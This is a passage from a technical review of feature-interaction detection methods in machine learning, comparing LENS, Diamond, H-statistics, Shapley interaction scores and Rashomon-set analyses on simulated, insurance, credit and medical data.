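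where both averages are over the grid cells. On a 2 by 2 grid, suppose the discovery pattern is 0.2 in two opposite corners and −0.2 in the other two. If the confirmation model has the same pattern with values of 0.15, the ratio is 75%. If its signs are reversed, the ratio is −75%. On larger grids, two patterns of the same size can also have a ratio near zero because their highs and lows don't line up.

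The null hypothesis is that the reproduced strength is no more than the largest of three numbers: a quarter of the pair's strength in the discovery model, a quarter of the typical strength of all pairs, and 2% of the standard deviation of the predictions. Gao and Sun fixed these fractions in advance.

They illustrate the test with 678,013 French car insurance policies and boosted trees that predict how often a customer makes a claim. The strengths are on the scale of the logarithm of the claim rate, where 0.01 is about a 1% change in the rate:

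| | Vehicle age × brand | Vehicle age × region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank by strength among 36 pairs | 1 | 5 |
| Strength in the discovery model | 0.151 | 0.060 |
| A quarter of the pair's own strength | 0.038 | 0.015 |
| A quarter of the typical strength | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2% of the spread of predictions | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Share reproduced | 78% | 3% |
| Reproduced strength | 0.118 | 0.002 |
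| Kept? | Yes | No |

The interaction between vehicle age and brand comes mostly from new cars of one brand, which had 0.45 claims per policy per year. Older cars of that brand had 0.08, and new cars of other brands had between 0.10 and 0.19. Both models learned this pattern. For vehicle age and region, each model learned corrections for new cars in each region. The corrections were about equally large in the two models, but the regions they marked as riskier rarely matched. Keeping the five strongest pairs would have included vehicle age and region.

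The confirmation model removes patterns caused by noise in one sample, because the noise in the other sample is independent, but it can't remove errors that the algorithm makes every time. In the three-leaf tree, for example, the false product term would have a replication ratio of 100%. Gao and Sun prove that a test based on the ratio alone can keep such patterns however weak they are, which is why LENS also requires a minimum strength. LENS can also miss interactions that cancel in partial dependence, such as those in x1·x2·x3.

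### Comparing the tests

Gao and Sun compared LENS with Diamond, iLOCO and several other methods on simulated data with 20,000 rows. Their "additive" data contain three main effects and no interactions, and their "sparse" data add three interactions. Both have 50 features. They also used F1 to F10 with 30 features. Each number is an average over 20 runs per function:

| Method | Model | Additive: runs that report any pair | Sparse: share of list that is false | Sparse: share of true pairs found | F1–F10: share of list that is false | F1–F10: share of true pairs found |
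| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LENS | XGBoost | 10% | 1% | 100% | 0% | 62% |
| LENS | Neural network | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 66% |
| Diamond | XGBoost | 90% | 18% | 93% | 7% | 31% |
| Diamond | Neural network | 65% | 14% | 93% | 10% | 29% |
| H² with 100 refits | XGBoost | 100% | 96% | 100% | 72% | 96% |
| iLOCO-Split | XGBoost | 45% | 98% | 100% | 67% | 60% |
| iLOCO-MP | Small trees | 100% | 99% | 100% | 99% | 30% |
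| FAST | Boosted additive model | 30% | 85% | 100% | 51% | 90% |

On additive data, every reported pair is false, so the FDR is the probability of reporting any pairs at all, regardless of how many. Diamond with XGBoost reported 2.6 pairs on average, while iLOCO-MP reported 610. Gao and Sun explain that leaving a feature out of iLOCO-MP changes how often the remaining small models use each of the other features, which can produce a nonzero score even for an additive function.

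LENS clearly had the fewest false pairs. It found more of the true pairs on F1 to F10 than Diamond did, but far fewer than H² or FAST. Gao and Sun's main result is that LENS with XGBoost finds 91% of the interactions, but this counts only the 64 pairs whose strength is at least 2% of the function's standard deviation. LENS uses nearly the same limit to decide which pairs to report, so this measure favors it. It found 62% of all 104 true pairs. Diamond found about half as many as LENS by either measure.

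The ranking of the methods warrants caution because Gao and Sun developed LENS and designed the additive and sparse data themselves, and because the methods test different hypotheses. In 96% of Diamond's false pairs on additive data, both features had main effects, and the trained model had spread a little of those effects over the pair. These interactions were in the model but not in the true function. Diamond's knockoff count also leaves out pairs of this kind.

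LENS is also the only method in the table that ignores interactions below a minimum strength. Without that minimum, LENS with XGBoost reported false pairs in every additive run with 30 or 50 features, and LENS with the neural network and 50 features reported 403 on average. Other methods might improve a lot if they ignored weak interactions too. But the minimum strength isn't enough by itself. When Gao and Sun applied it to the discovery model alone, XGBoost still produced about three false pairs in every additive run.

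### How the minimum strength sets the list

The significance level has almost no influence on which pairs LENS reports, because the test uses thousands of rows and the standard errors are tiny. For vehicle age and brand, for example, the reproduced strength was 0.08 above the minimum, with a standard error of 0.0002. Raising the significance level from 0.01 to 0.2 changed none of the lists on the simulated data, and changed one list by one pair on the real data.

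The minimum strength matters much more. In this table, the additive columns combine the data with independent and correlated features, and the F1–F10 columns count only the 64 stronger pairs:

| Minimum, as a share of the spread of predictions | Additive runs with a false pair, XGBoost | Additive runs with a false pair, neural network | F1–F10 pairs found, XGBoost | F1–F10 pairs found, neural network | Insurance pairs kept |
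| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 13.0 |
| 1% | 33% | 45% | 100% | 100% | 13.0 |
| 2% | 6% | 7% | 91% | 100% | 12.0 |
| 3% | 0% | 2% | 82% | 88% | 9.0 |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 64% | 70% | 5.2 |

Gao and Sun chose 2% after three trial runs, which they excluded from the results. It was the lowest value they tried at which both algorithms reported false pairs in fewer than a tenth of the additive runs and almost always recovered exactly the three true pairs in the sparse data. The same criteria could give a different value on other data.

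Raising the required share of a pair's own strength from a quarter to a half made no real difference on the simulated data, but it cut the insurance list from 12 pairs to about six, because many of those interactions reproduced only partly.

I think this is a sensible way to set a cutoff, as long as the user understands that "significant at 5%" describes little of how LENS chose the list. With enough data, even a useless interaction becomes significant. Gao and Sun suggest replacing the 2% with a size that matters in practice. For instance, an insurer could ignore any interaction that changes the claim rate by less than 1%.

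### What splitting the data costs

LENS needs only two models for any number of pairs, and tested 1,225 pairs in about four minutes. But each model is trained on only a third of the data, so weak interactions are harder to confirm. On the insurance data, LENS kept 6.6 pairs on average when each model had 20,000 policies, 9 with 50,000 and 12 with about 184,000. Of the pairs it kept with 20,000 policies, 73% were also kept with all the data.

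The shorter lists were still useful for prediction. With 20,000 policies, an additive model predicted better than the boosted trees, and it improved further when Gao and Sun added the few pairs that LENS had kept. It then also predicted better than an additive model with all 36 pairs. With the full data, the 12 pairs gave 90% of the improvement from adding all 36.

The third part of the data could be much smaller than the other two, since it only supplies rows for averaging. Swapping the roles of the three parts and combining the results would use the data more fully, but Gao and Sun's proof of error control doesn't cover this.

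Splitting the data also means that LENS tests a discovery model trained on only part of it, while companies usually deploy a model trained on all their data. To audit a deployed model, one could treat it as the discovery model and collect new data for the confirmation model and the test.

When interactions are weak, the list also depends heavily on how the data are split. Gao and Sun repeated the analysis with five different splits of two credit datasets. For the dataset of 10,459 loan applications, LENS kept two of 253 pairs on average, and two lists typically shared only 5% of the pairs that appeared on either. For the dataset of 30,000 credit card holders, it kept about five pairs, and the overlap was 21%. Only one pair in the credit card data, combining a customer's latest repayment status with the latest bill, appeared in all five lists.

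## Disagreement between detectors and between equally accurate models

Two lists of interactions from the same dataset can differ for three reasons. Two detectors may score the same model differently, one detector may give different results for models that predict equally well, or one procedure may select different pairs from different samples. The credit lists that changed from split to split are an example of the third. These causes need different remedies. More data can make the lists from different samples agree, but it can't do the same for two detectors that measure different quantities.

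### Measuring disagreement

Suppose two detectors rank the six pairs that four features form:

| Pair | Rank by detector A | Rank by detector B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x1, x2 | 1 | 2 |
| x1, x3 | 2 | 1 |
| x2, x3 | 3 | 6 |
| x1, x4 | 4 | 3 |
| x2, x4 | 5 | 4 |
| x3, x4 | 6 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares the complete rankings. If d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs, it is

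1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n·(n² − 1))

which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Here the squared differences add up to 14, so the correlation is 1 − 84/210 = 0.6.

Top-k overlap is the share of the first k entries that two rankings have in common. The two top-three lists share two pairs, so their overlap is two out of three, or 67%. Jaccard similarity is the number of pairs on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The lists contain four distinct pairs between them, so their Jaccard similarity is 2/4, or 0.5.

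Rank correlation is a poor measure of agreement between detectors when most pairs don't interact. Fifty features give 1,225 pairs, and if two detectors ranked the ten strongest identically but ordered the rest at random, their correlation would be only about 0.02. Jaccard similarity can be low even when two lists don't contradict each other. If one detector lists three pairs and another lists those three plus nine others, the similarity is 0.25.

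Chance agreement also depends on the number of candidate pairs. Two random lists of five pairs share 0.7 pairs on average when drawn from 36 candidates, and 0.1 when drawn from 253.

### Different detectors

Gao and Sun compared detectors on the twelve simulated functions that they used to test the H-statistic. The table shows the share of true pairs that each detector ranked in its top 15, and the average precision of its whole ranking:

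| Detector | Model | True pairs in top 15 | Average precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interaction energy | XGBoost | 88% | 0.90 |
| TreeSHAP | XGBoost | 87% | 0.88 |
| H² | XGBoost | 48% | 0.38 |
| Interaction energy | Neural network | 95% | 0.96 |
| Integrated Hessians | Neural network | 94% | 0.95 |
| NID | Neural network | 67% | 0.62 |
| TreeSHAP-IQ | Reference program | 87% | 0.87 |
| Archipelago | Reference program | 77% | 0.63 |
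| SHAP-IQ | Reference program | 72% | 0.71 |
| Faith-Shap | Reference program | 56% | 0.49 |
| hstats | Reference program | 46% | 0.38 |
| Iterative random forests | Reference program | 44% | 0.22 |

Integrated Hessians adds up a network's second derivatives along a path from a baseline to each row. SHAP-IQ estimates Shapley interaction values for any model by sampling, and Faith-Shap computes the interaction values that best reproduce the model's outputs.

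The three XGBoost rows use the same fitted models, as do the three neural-network rows, so any difference within either group comes from the detector. For the other six detectors, Gao and Sun ran reference implementations, so a difference could also come from the model or the settings. These seem to matter little where we can check. The H² result from the hstats program is within two percentage points of Gao and Sun's own calculation, and TreeSHAP-IQ matches TreeSHAP.

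H² scores poorly on XGBoost mainly because of its denominator. NID may be at a disadvantage on the network because it relies on an L1 penalty during training, which Gao and Sun don't mention using.

The choice of model also affects how many true pairs a detector finds. Interaction energy found 88% of them with XGBoost and 95% with the network. This difference is larger than the one between interaction energy and TreeSHAP on the same XGBoost models.

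The table shows how well each detector agrees with the truth, which limits how much two detectors can disagree. If one finds 88% of the true pairs and another finds 87%, they must have at least 75% of the true pairs in common. Two detectors that find 48% and 44% may have none in common.

Britton measured agreement directly. For boosted trees on three datasets, Britton checked how often the features in VINE's explanations were among the top three partners according to the H-statistic:

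| Dataset | VINE partners in the H top three | Expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | 60.5% | 30% |
| Boston house prices | 64.2% | 23.1% |
| Bicycle rentals | 65.7% | 27.3% |

The chance values should be slightly higher, at 33%, 25% and 30%, because a feature can't be its own partner. The two detectors agree much more than chance, but more than a third of VINE's partners are outside the top three. Britton expected some differences, since an interaction may be strong only over a narrow range of a feature.

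### When both detectors are right

Interaction energy and TreeSHAP performed almost equally well in Gao and Sun's test, but they can rank the same pairs in opposite orders. Let five independent features be −1 or 1 equally often, and let the model be

f = x1·x2 + 3·x3·x4·x5

| Score | x1 and x2 | x3 and x4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interaction energy | 1 | 0 |
| Average absolute Shapley interaction value | 1 | 1.5 |

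The joint effect of x3 and x4 changes sign with x5, so it cancels in the energy but not in the row-by-row Shapley values.

Both scores are correct. An analyst who wants to add one pair to an additive model should use the energy, because a term for x1 and x2 would explain a tenth of the output's variance, while a term for x3 and x4 would explain none. But an auditor who wants to know which features combine in individual predictions should use the Shapley values. Switching x3 moves every prediction by 6, in a direction that depends on x4 and x5, while switching x1 moves each one by only 2.

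Detectors can also disagree because one of them is wrong. NID gives ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(−x1 − x2) a score of 2, although the inputs don't interact under any definition.

### Rashomon sets

Many models can predict a dataset about equally well while using its features differently. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the Akira Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Because of this effect, even a perfect detector would give different results for different models.

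The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is at most the loss of a reference model plus a tolerance ε. Some researchers use a relative tolerance instead, with a limit of (1 + ε) times the reference loss. If the reference loss is 0.2 and ε is 0.05, the limit is 0.25 by the first definition and 0.21 by the second, so two studies with the same ε may describe sets of very different sizes.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set*, applied this idea to interactions. Their opening example is the quadratic equation ax² + bx + c = 0, which has two roots:

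(−b + √(b² − 4ac)) / 2a and (−b − √(b² − 4ac)) / 2a

If either root of a quadratic counts as correct, a model that computes the larger root and a model that computes the smaller root both make no errors, but they contain different interactions. With a fixed at 1, moving b from 3 to 5 and c from 0 to 2 gives a mixed difference of about +0.56 for the larger root and −0.56 for the smaller one. These two models predict different numbers. When x1 and x2 are nearly identical, however, models can contain different interactions and still make almost the same predictions, because one can use x1·x2 where another uses x1².

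### Clouds of interaction scores

Li and colleagues score a pair of features in one model as φ12 − φ1 − φ2, where φ12 is the increase in loss from shuffling both features, and φ1 and φ2 are the increases from shuffling each one alone. This is the subtraction that worked best for Wright and colleagues in random forests. A pair's cloud is the set of its scores across the Rashomon set, and Li and colleagues summarise the cloud by its lowest and highest values.

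A score of zero means "no interaction" only under certain conditions. With squared error and independent features, every additive model scores zero. Correlated features can change this. Suppose the model x1 + x2 predicts perfectly and its features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. If we replace each shuffled feature with independent values, φ1 and φ2 are both 2 and φ12 is 5.8, so the score is 1.8. A different loss can also make the score nonzero. With absolute error and independent features that are −1 or 1 equally often, the same model scores −0.5.

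Nobody can list every model in the Rashomon set of a neural network, so Li and colleagues sample it by modifying one trained network. They multiply each input by a number close to 1 before it enters the network:

1. Start with every multiplier at 1.
2. Raise one multiplier in small steps until the loss exceeds the limit, then continue with steps a tenth as large to locate the boundary. Do the same downwards.
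3. Repeat this for each feature.
4. Combine the multipliers of two features and compute the pair's score in the resulting models.

This needs no retraining, but it reaches only a small part of the set. If the network computes g(x1) + h(x2), the modified version computes g(m1·x1) + h(m2·x2), which is still additive. If the modified version is additive, so is the original, because nonzero multipliers can be divided out. Nonzero multipliers can therefore strengthen or weaken an interaction but cannot create or remove one. For example, they can turn x1·x2 into 0.9·x1·x2 but not into x1².

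Li and colleagues argue that a modified version of the reference model can stand in for any model in the set, but their proof covers only matching the other model's loss. Two models with equal loss can have different interactions.

Some of the combined models may also fall outside the set. For the model x1 + x2 + x1·x2 with independent standard normal features, multiplying either input by 1.07 raises the mean squared error by about 0.01, but multiplying both by 1.07 raises it by about 0.03. Multiplying one by 1.07 and the other by 0.93 raises it by only about 0.01. Li and colleagues use such differences in "halo plots", which show how the joint increase in loss varies when the sum of the separate increases is fixed. For an additive model with independent features, the plot is a circle.

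They tested the method on records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where the task is to predict reoffending from six features. They compared their multipliers with two other ways of sampling good networks: training from new random seeds, and perturbing the trained weights in directions that raise the loss. The tolerance was 0.05. These are the ranges for five of the 15 pairs, in units of 0.00001:

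| Pair | New random seeds | Perturbed weights | Multipliers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age, race | −0.8 to 0.6 | −26 to 11 | −89 to 207 |
| Race, prior offences | −1.2 to 1.8 | −29 to 23 | −151 to 673 |
| Prior offences, juvenile crime | −2.1 to 1.9 | −19 to 22 | −680 to 259 |
| Gender, current charge | −2.0 to 1.6 | −35 to 21 | −1,362 to 371 |
| Juvenile crime, current charge | −2.1 to 2.3 | −22 to 50 | −917 to 69 |

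Across all 15 pairs, the multipliers gave ranges about 80 to 480 times as wide as those from new seeds. The pair with the widest range was gender and current charge with the multipliers, but juvenile crime and current charge with the other two methods. With all three methods, every range includes zero.

Li and colleagues count a wider range as a better result because it shows more of what the set contains. That is reasonable only if all the sampled models are within the tolerance. The narrow ranges from new seeds suggest that retraining this network alone would reveal almost none of the variation.

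Li and colleagues also tried to recover interactions that a network had failed to learn. They trained a network on data from a known function of 40 features, and its interaction scores separated true pairs from false ones with an AUC of only 0.56, close to chance. In the Rashomon set, the range of scores for each pair extended past the detection threshold, so they conclude that other good models can make up for the interactions the network missed. But one of the four pairs they plot doesn't interact in the true function, and if its range also passes the threshold, then passing the threshold doesn't identify the true pairs.

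In the quadratic example, one sampled model had a lower score for the pair a and b than for a and c, although the true value for a and b is about 15 times as large.

### Later work on sampling good models

The group's follow-up, *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (Li, Barnard and Deng, 2024), requires a sampling method to accept any reference model and loss function, and to avoid returning several models that give the same explanation. The second requirement saves effort because Rashomon sets can be enormous. With ten yes/no features, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible decision trees of depth four. The 2026 conference version, *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, keeps both requirements and calls for a small set of models whose explanations differ.

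Most other recent work covers the importance of single features, but its findings probably apply to interactions too. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) searches several kinds of model and their settings at once. On one dataset, most good decision trees gave a feature about prior offences an importance near zero or near one. When the search covered several kinds of model, many values lay between 0.25 and 0.6. The range of importance values therefore depends on which kinds of model the analyst includes.

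*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term "empirical Rashomon set" for the good models that particular training procedures reach. For neural networks, this set is usually all that anyone can study. The paper also distinguishes between the number of good models, how much their predictions differ, and how much the features they use differ. Two models can make the same predictions from different features, so comparing predictions alone would miss differences in the features they use.

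### Different kinds of model on the same patients

Chen and colleagues applied Diamond, their knockoff-based test, to records of 442 diabetes patients with ten features each. They used six kinds of model to predict how far the disease had progressed a year later: a multilayer perceptron, a transformer for tables, two boosted-tree programs, a factorization machine and a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns a curve for each connection.

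Three of the six kinds of model pointed to an interaction between body mass index and triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. The transformer instead pointed to interactions between blood pressure and high-density lipoprotein ("good" cholesterol) and between age and sex. Chen and colleagues did not match the models for accuracy, so this isn't strictly a comparison within one Rashomon set.

They found publications that seem to support both results, but this evidence can't settle the disagreement. The studies of body mass index and triglycerides link high values of both to a greater risk of diabetes, which would also be true if the two effects were additive. For age and sex, they cite evidence that men tend to be diagnosed younger, which doesn't show that the two features interact in how the disease progresses.

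Majority voting would favour body mass index and triglycerides. On the fruit fly data, however, the transformer and the factorization machine both found more known interactions than the multilayer perceptron and the tree ensembles did. The factorization machine had four known pairs in its top five. Chen and colleagues conclude that more capable models such as transformers identify interactions better, and that factorization machines do worse. The factorization machine's result on the fly data doesn't fit this conclusion, although a difference of one pair is weak evidence either way.

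### Different samples

LENS lists can be unstable when interactions are weak, as in the two credit datasets. The Jaccard similarity between lists from different splits averaged 0.05 for the loan applications and 0.21 for the card holders. On the loan data, only two pairs appeared on two of the five lists. On the card data, two lists typically shared just under two pairs.

The card lists agree more on which features interact than on which pairs do. Their 26 entries cover 16 different pairs. The customer's latest repayment status appears in eight of those pairs and in 16 of the entries. The evidence that repayment status interacts with some other feature is therefore stronger than the evidence for most of its specific partners.

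Without a minimum strength, LENS kept longer lists of pairs, 23 for the loans and 35 for the cards. Gao and Sun report that these lists changed just as much between splits, and that adding the pairs to an additive model made its predictions worse.

The same procedure was much more stable on the French car insurance data, which has stronger interactions and far more rows. Eleven of the 36 pairs appeared on at least four of the five lists. Judging from the counts for each pair, two lists typically shared about ten pairs out of 14, a similarity of about 0.7.

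Held-out data can sometimes show which of two lists of interacting pairs is more useful. When each model had only 20,000 policies, Gao and Sun compared the LENS list with the seven strongest pairs in the discovery model. The lists were about equally long but shared only two pairs on average. In every split, adding the LENS pairs to an additive model lowered its error more than adding the seven strongest pairs did. The second model didn't reproduce most of the pairs that appeared only among the seven strongest.

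### Two studies of the same insurance data

Published analyses can differ in the detector, the model and the sample at once. Gao and Sun compared their results with two earlier studies of the French insurance data, one by Schelldorfer and Wüthrich and one by Havrylenko and Heger. Each study yields five interactions, and only two are on both lists. (The bonus-malus level is a score that rises after claims and falls after years without any.)

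| Interaction | Schelldorfer and Wüthrich | Havrylenko and Heger, boosted trees | LENS lists, out of five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driver age, bonus-malus level | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Vehicle age, fuel type | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Vehicle age, brand | Yes | No | 5 |
| Vehicle power, vehicle age | Yes | No | 5 |
| Vehicle power, brand | Yes | No | 4 |
| Driver age, region | No | Yes | 5 |
| Vehicle age, bonus-malus level | No | Yes | 4 |
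| Bonus-malus level, brand | No | Yes | 4 |

The Jaccard similarity is low, at 2/8 or 0.25, but it is about what we would expect from two correct but incomplete lists. All eight pairs are among the 11 that LENS found consistently. If those 11 are real and each study had picked five of them at random, the lists would share 25/11, or about 2.3, pairs on average.

Results also disagree within one study. Havrylenko and Heger's neural network ranked the interactions of region with vehicle age and with bonus-malus level highly, and their selection procedure recommended the one with bonus-malus level. Their boosted trees gave both interactions an H of zero. LENS never kept region with vehicle age, and kept region with bonus-malus level in one of five splits. These two interactions may be noise that the neural network learned.

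### Three responses

Choosing a detector to suit the question resolves disagreements in cases like x1·x2 + 3·x3·x4·x5, where two scores measure different things. But it also gives the analyst a lot of freedom. With a dozen detectors available, someone who wants to include or exclude a particular interaction can probably find a question that justifies using a detector that does so. Fixing the question before seeing any scores would prevent this. Even a well-chosen detector can't help, though, if the results change with the model or the sample.

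A second response is to report the range of importance values across good models. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) cites earlier research as establishing that importance is better reported as a range than as a single value. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) explains that analysts do this in the hope that some models in the set reflect the process behind the data. Readers can also see from a range that a result depends on an arbitrary choice of model.

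Nobody observes the whole range. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* notes that published summaries in genomics cover only the models that someone happened to fit. In the reoffending data, the choice of sampling method changed the width of the range by a factor of up to 480. Some models may also be missing for practical reasons. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) describes a dashboard that shows the top three features of each good model, except for some stacked ensembles that have no importance scores. A range is also the wrong answer for someone auditing a deployed model, because only that model affects applicants.

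The strictest response is to keep only the interactions that several models agree on. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2023) applies this kind of consensus to the importance of single features. Consensus removes errors that models make independently, but it also removes true interactions that some models miss. Suppose each of five models independently finds a true interaction with probability 0.8 and reports a false one with probability 0.1. Requiring all five to agree keeps only 33% of the true interactions. Requiring at least three to agree keeps 94%, but with 1,225 candidate pairs it also lets through about ten false ones.

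A pair of features can interact strongly in two models even when the models differ in which combinations of values raise the prediction. Gao and Sun tried keeping every pair that was strong enough in two XGBoost models, without checking whether these patterns matched. On simulated data with 50 features and three true interactions, this gave lists of about six pairs, half of them false. LENS avoids this problem by comparing the patterns.

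The most serious objection to consensus is that models can share a bias, like the three-leaf trees that learn the same false interaction from every sample. Using different kinds of model should remove some of these errors and some proxy pairs, but models trained on the same rows still share the noise in those rows. The models that agreed on body mass index and triglycerides all learned from the same 442 patients, so a chance pattern in that group could have caused their agreement.
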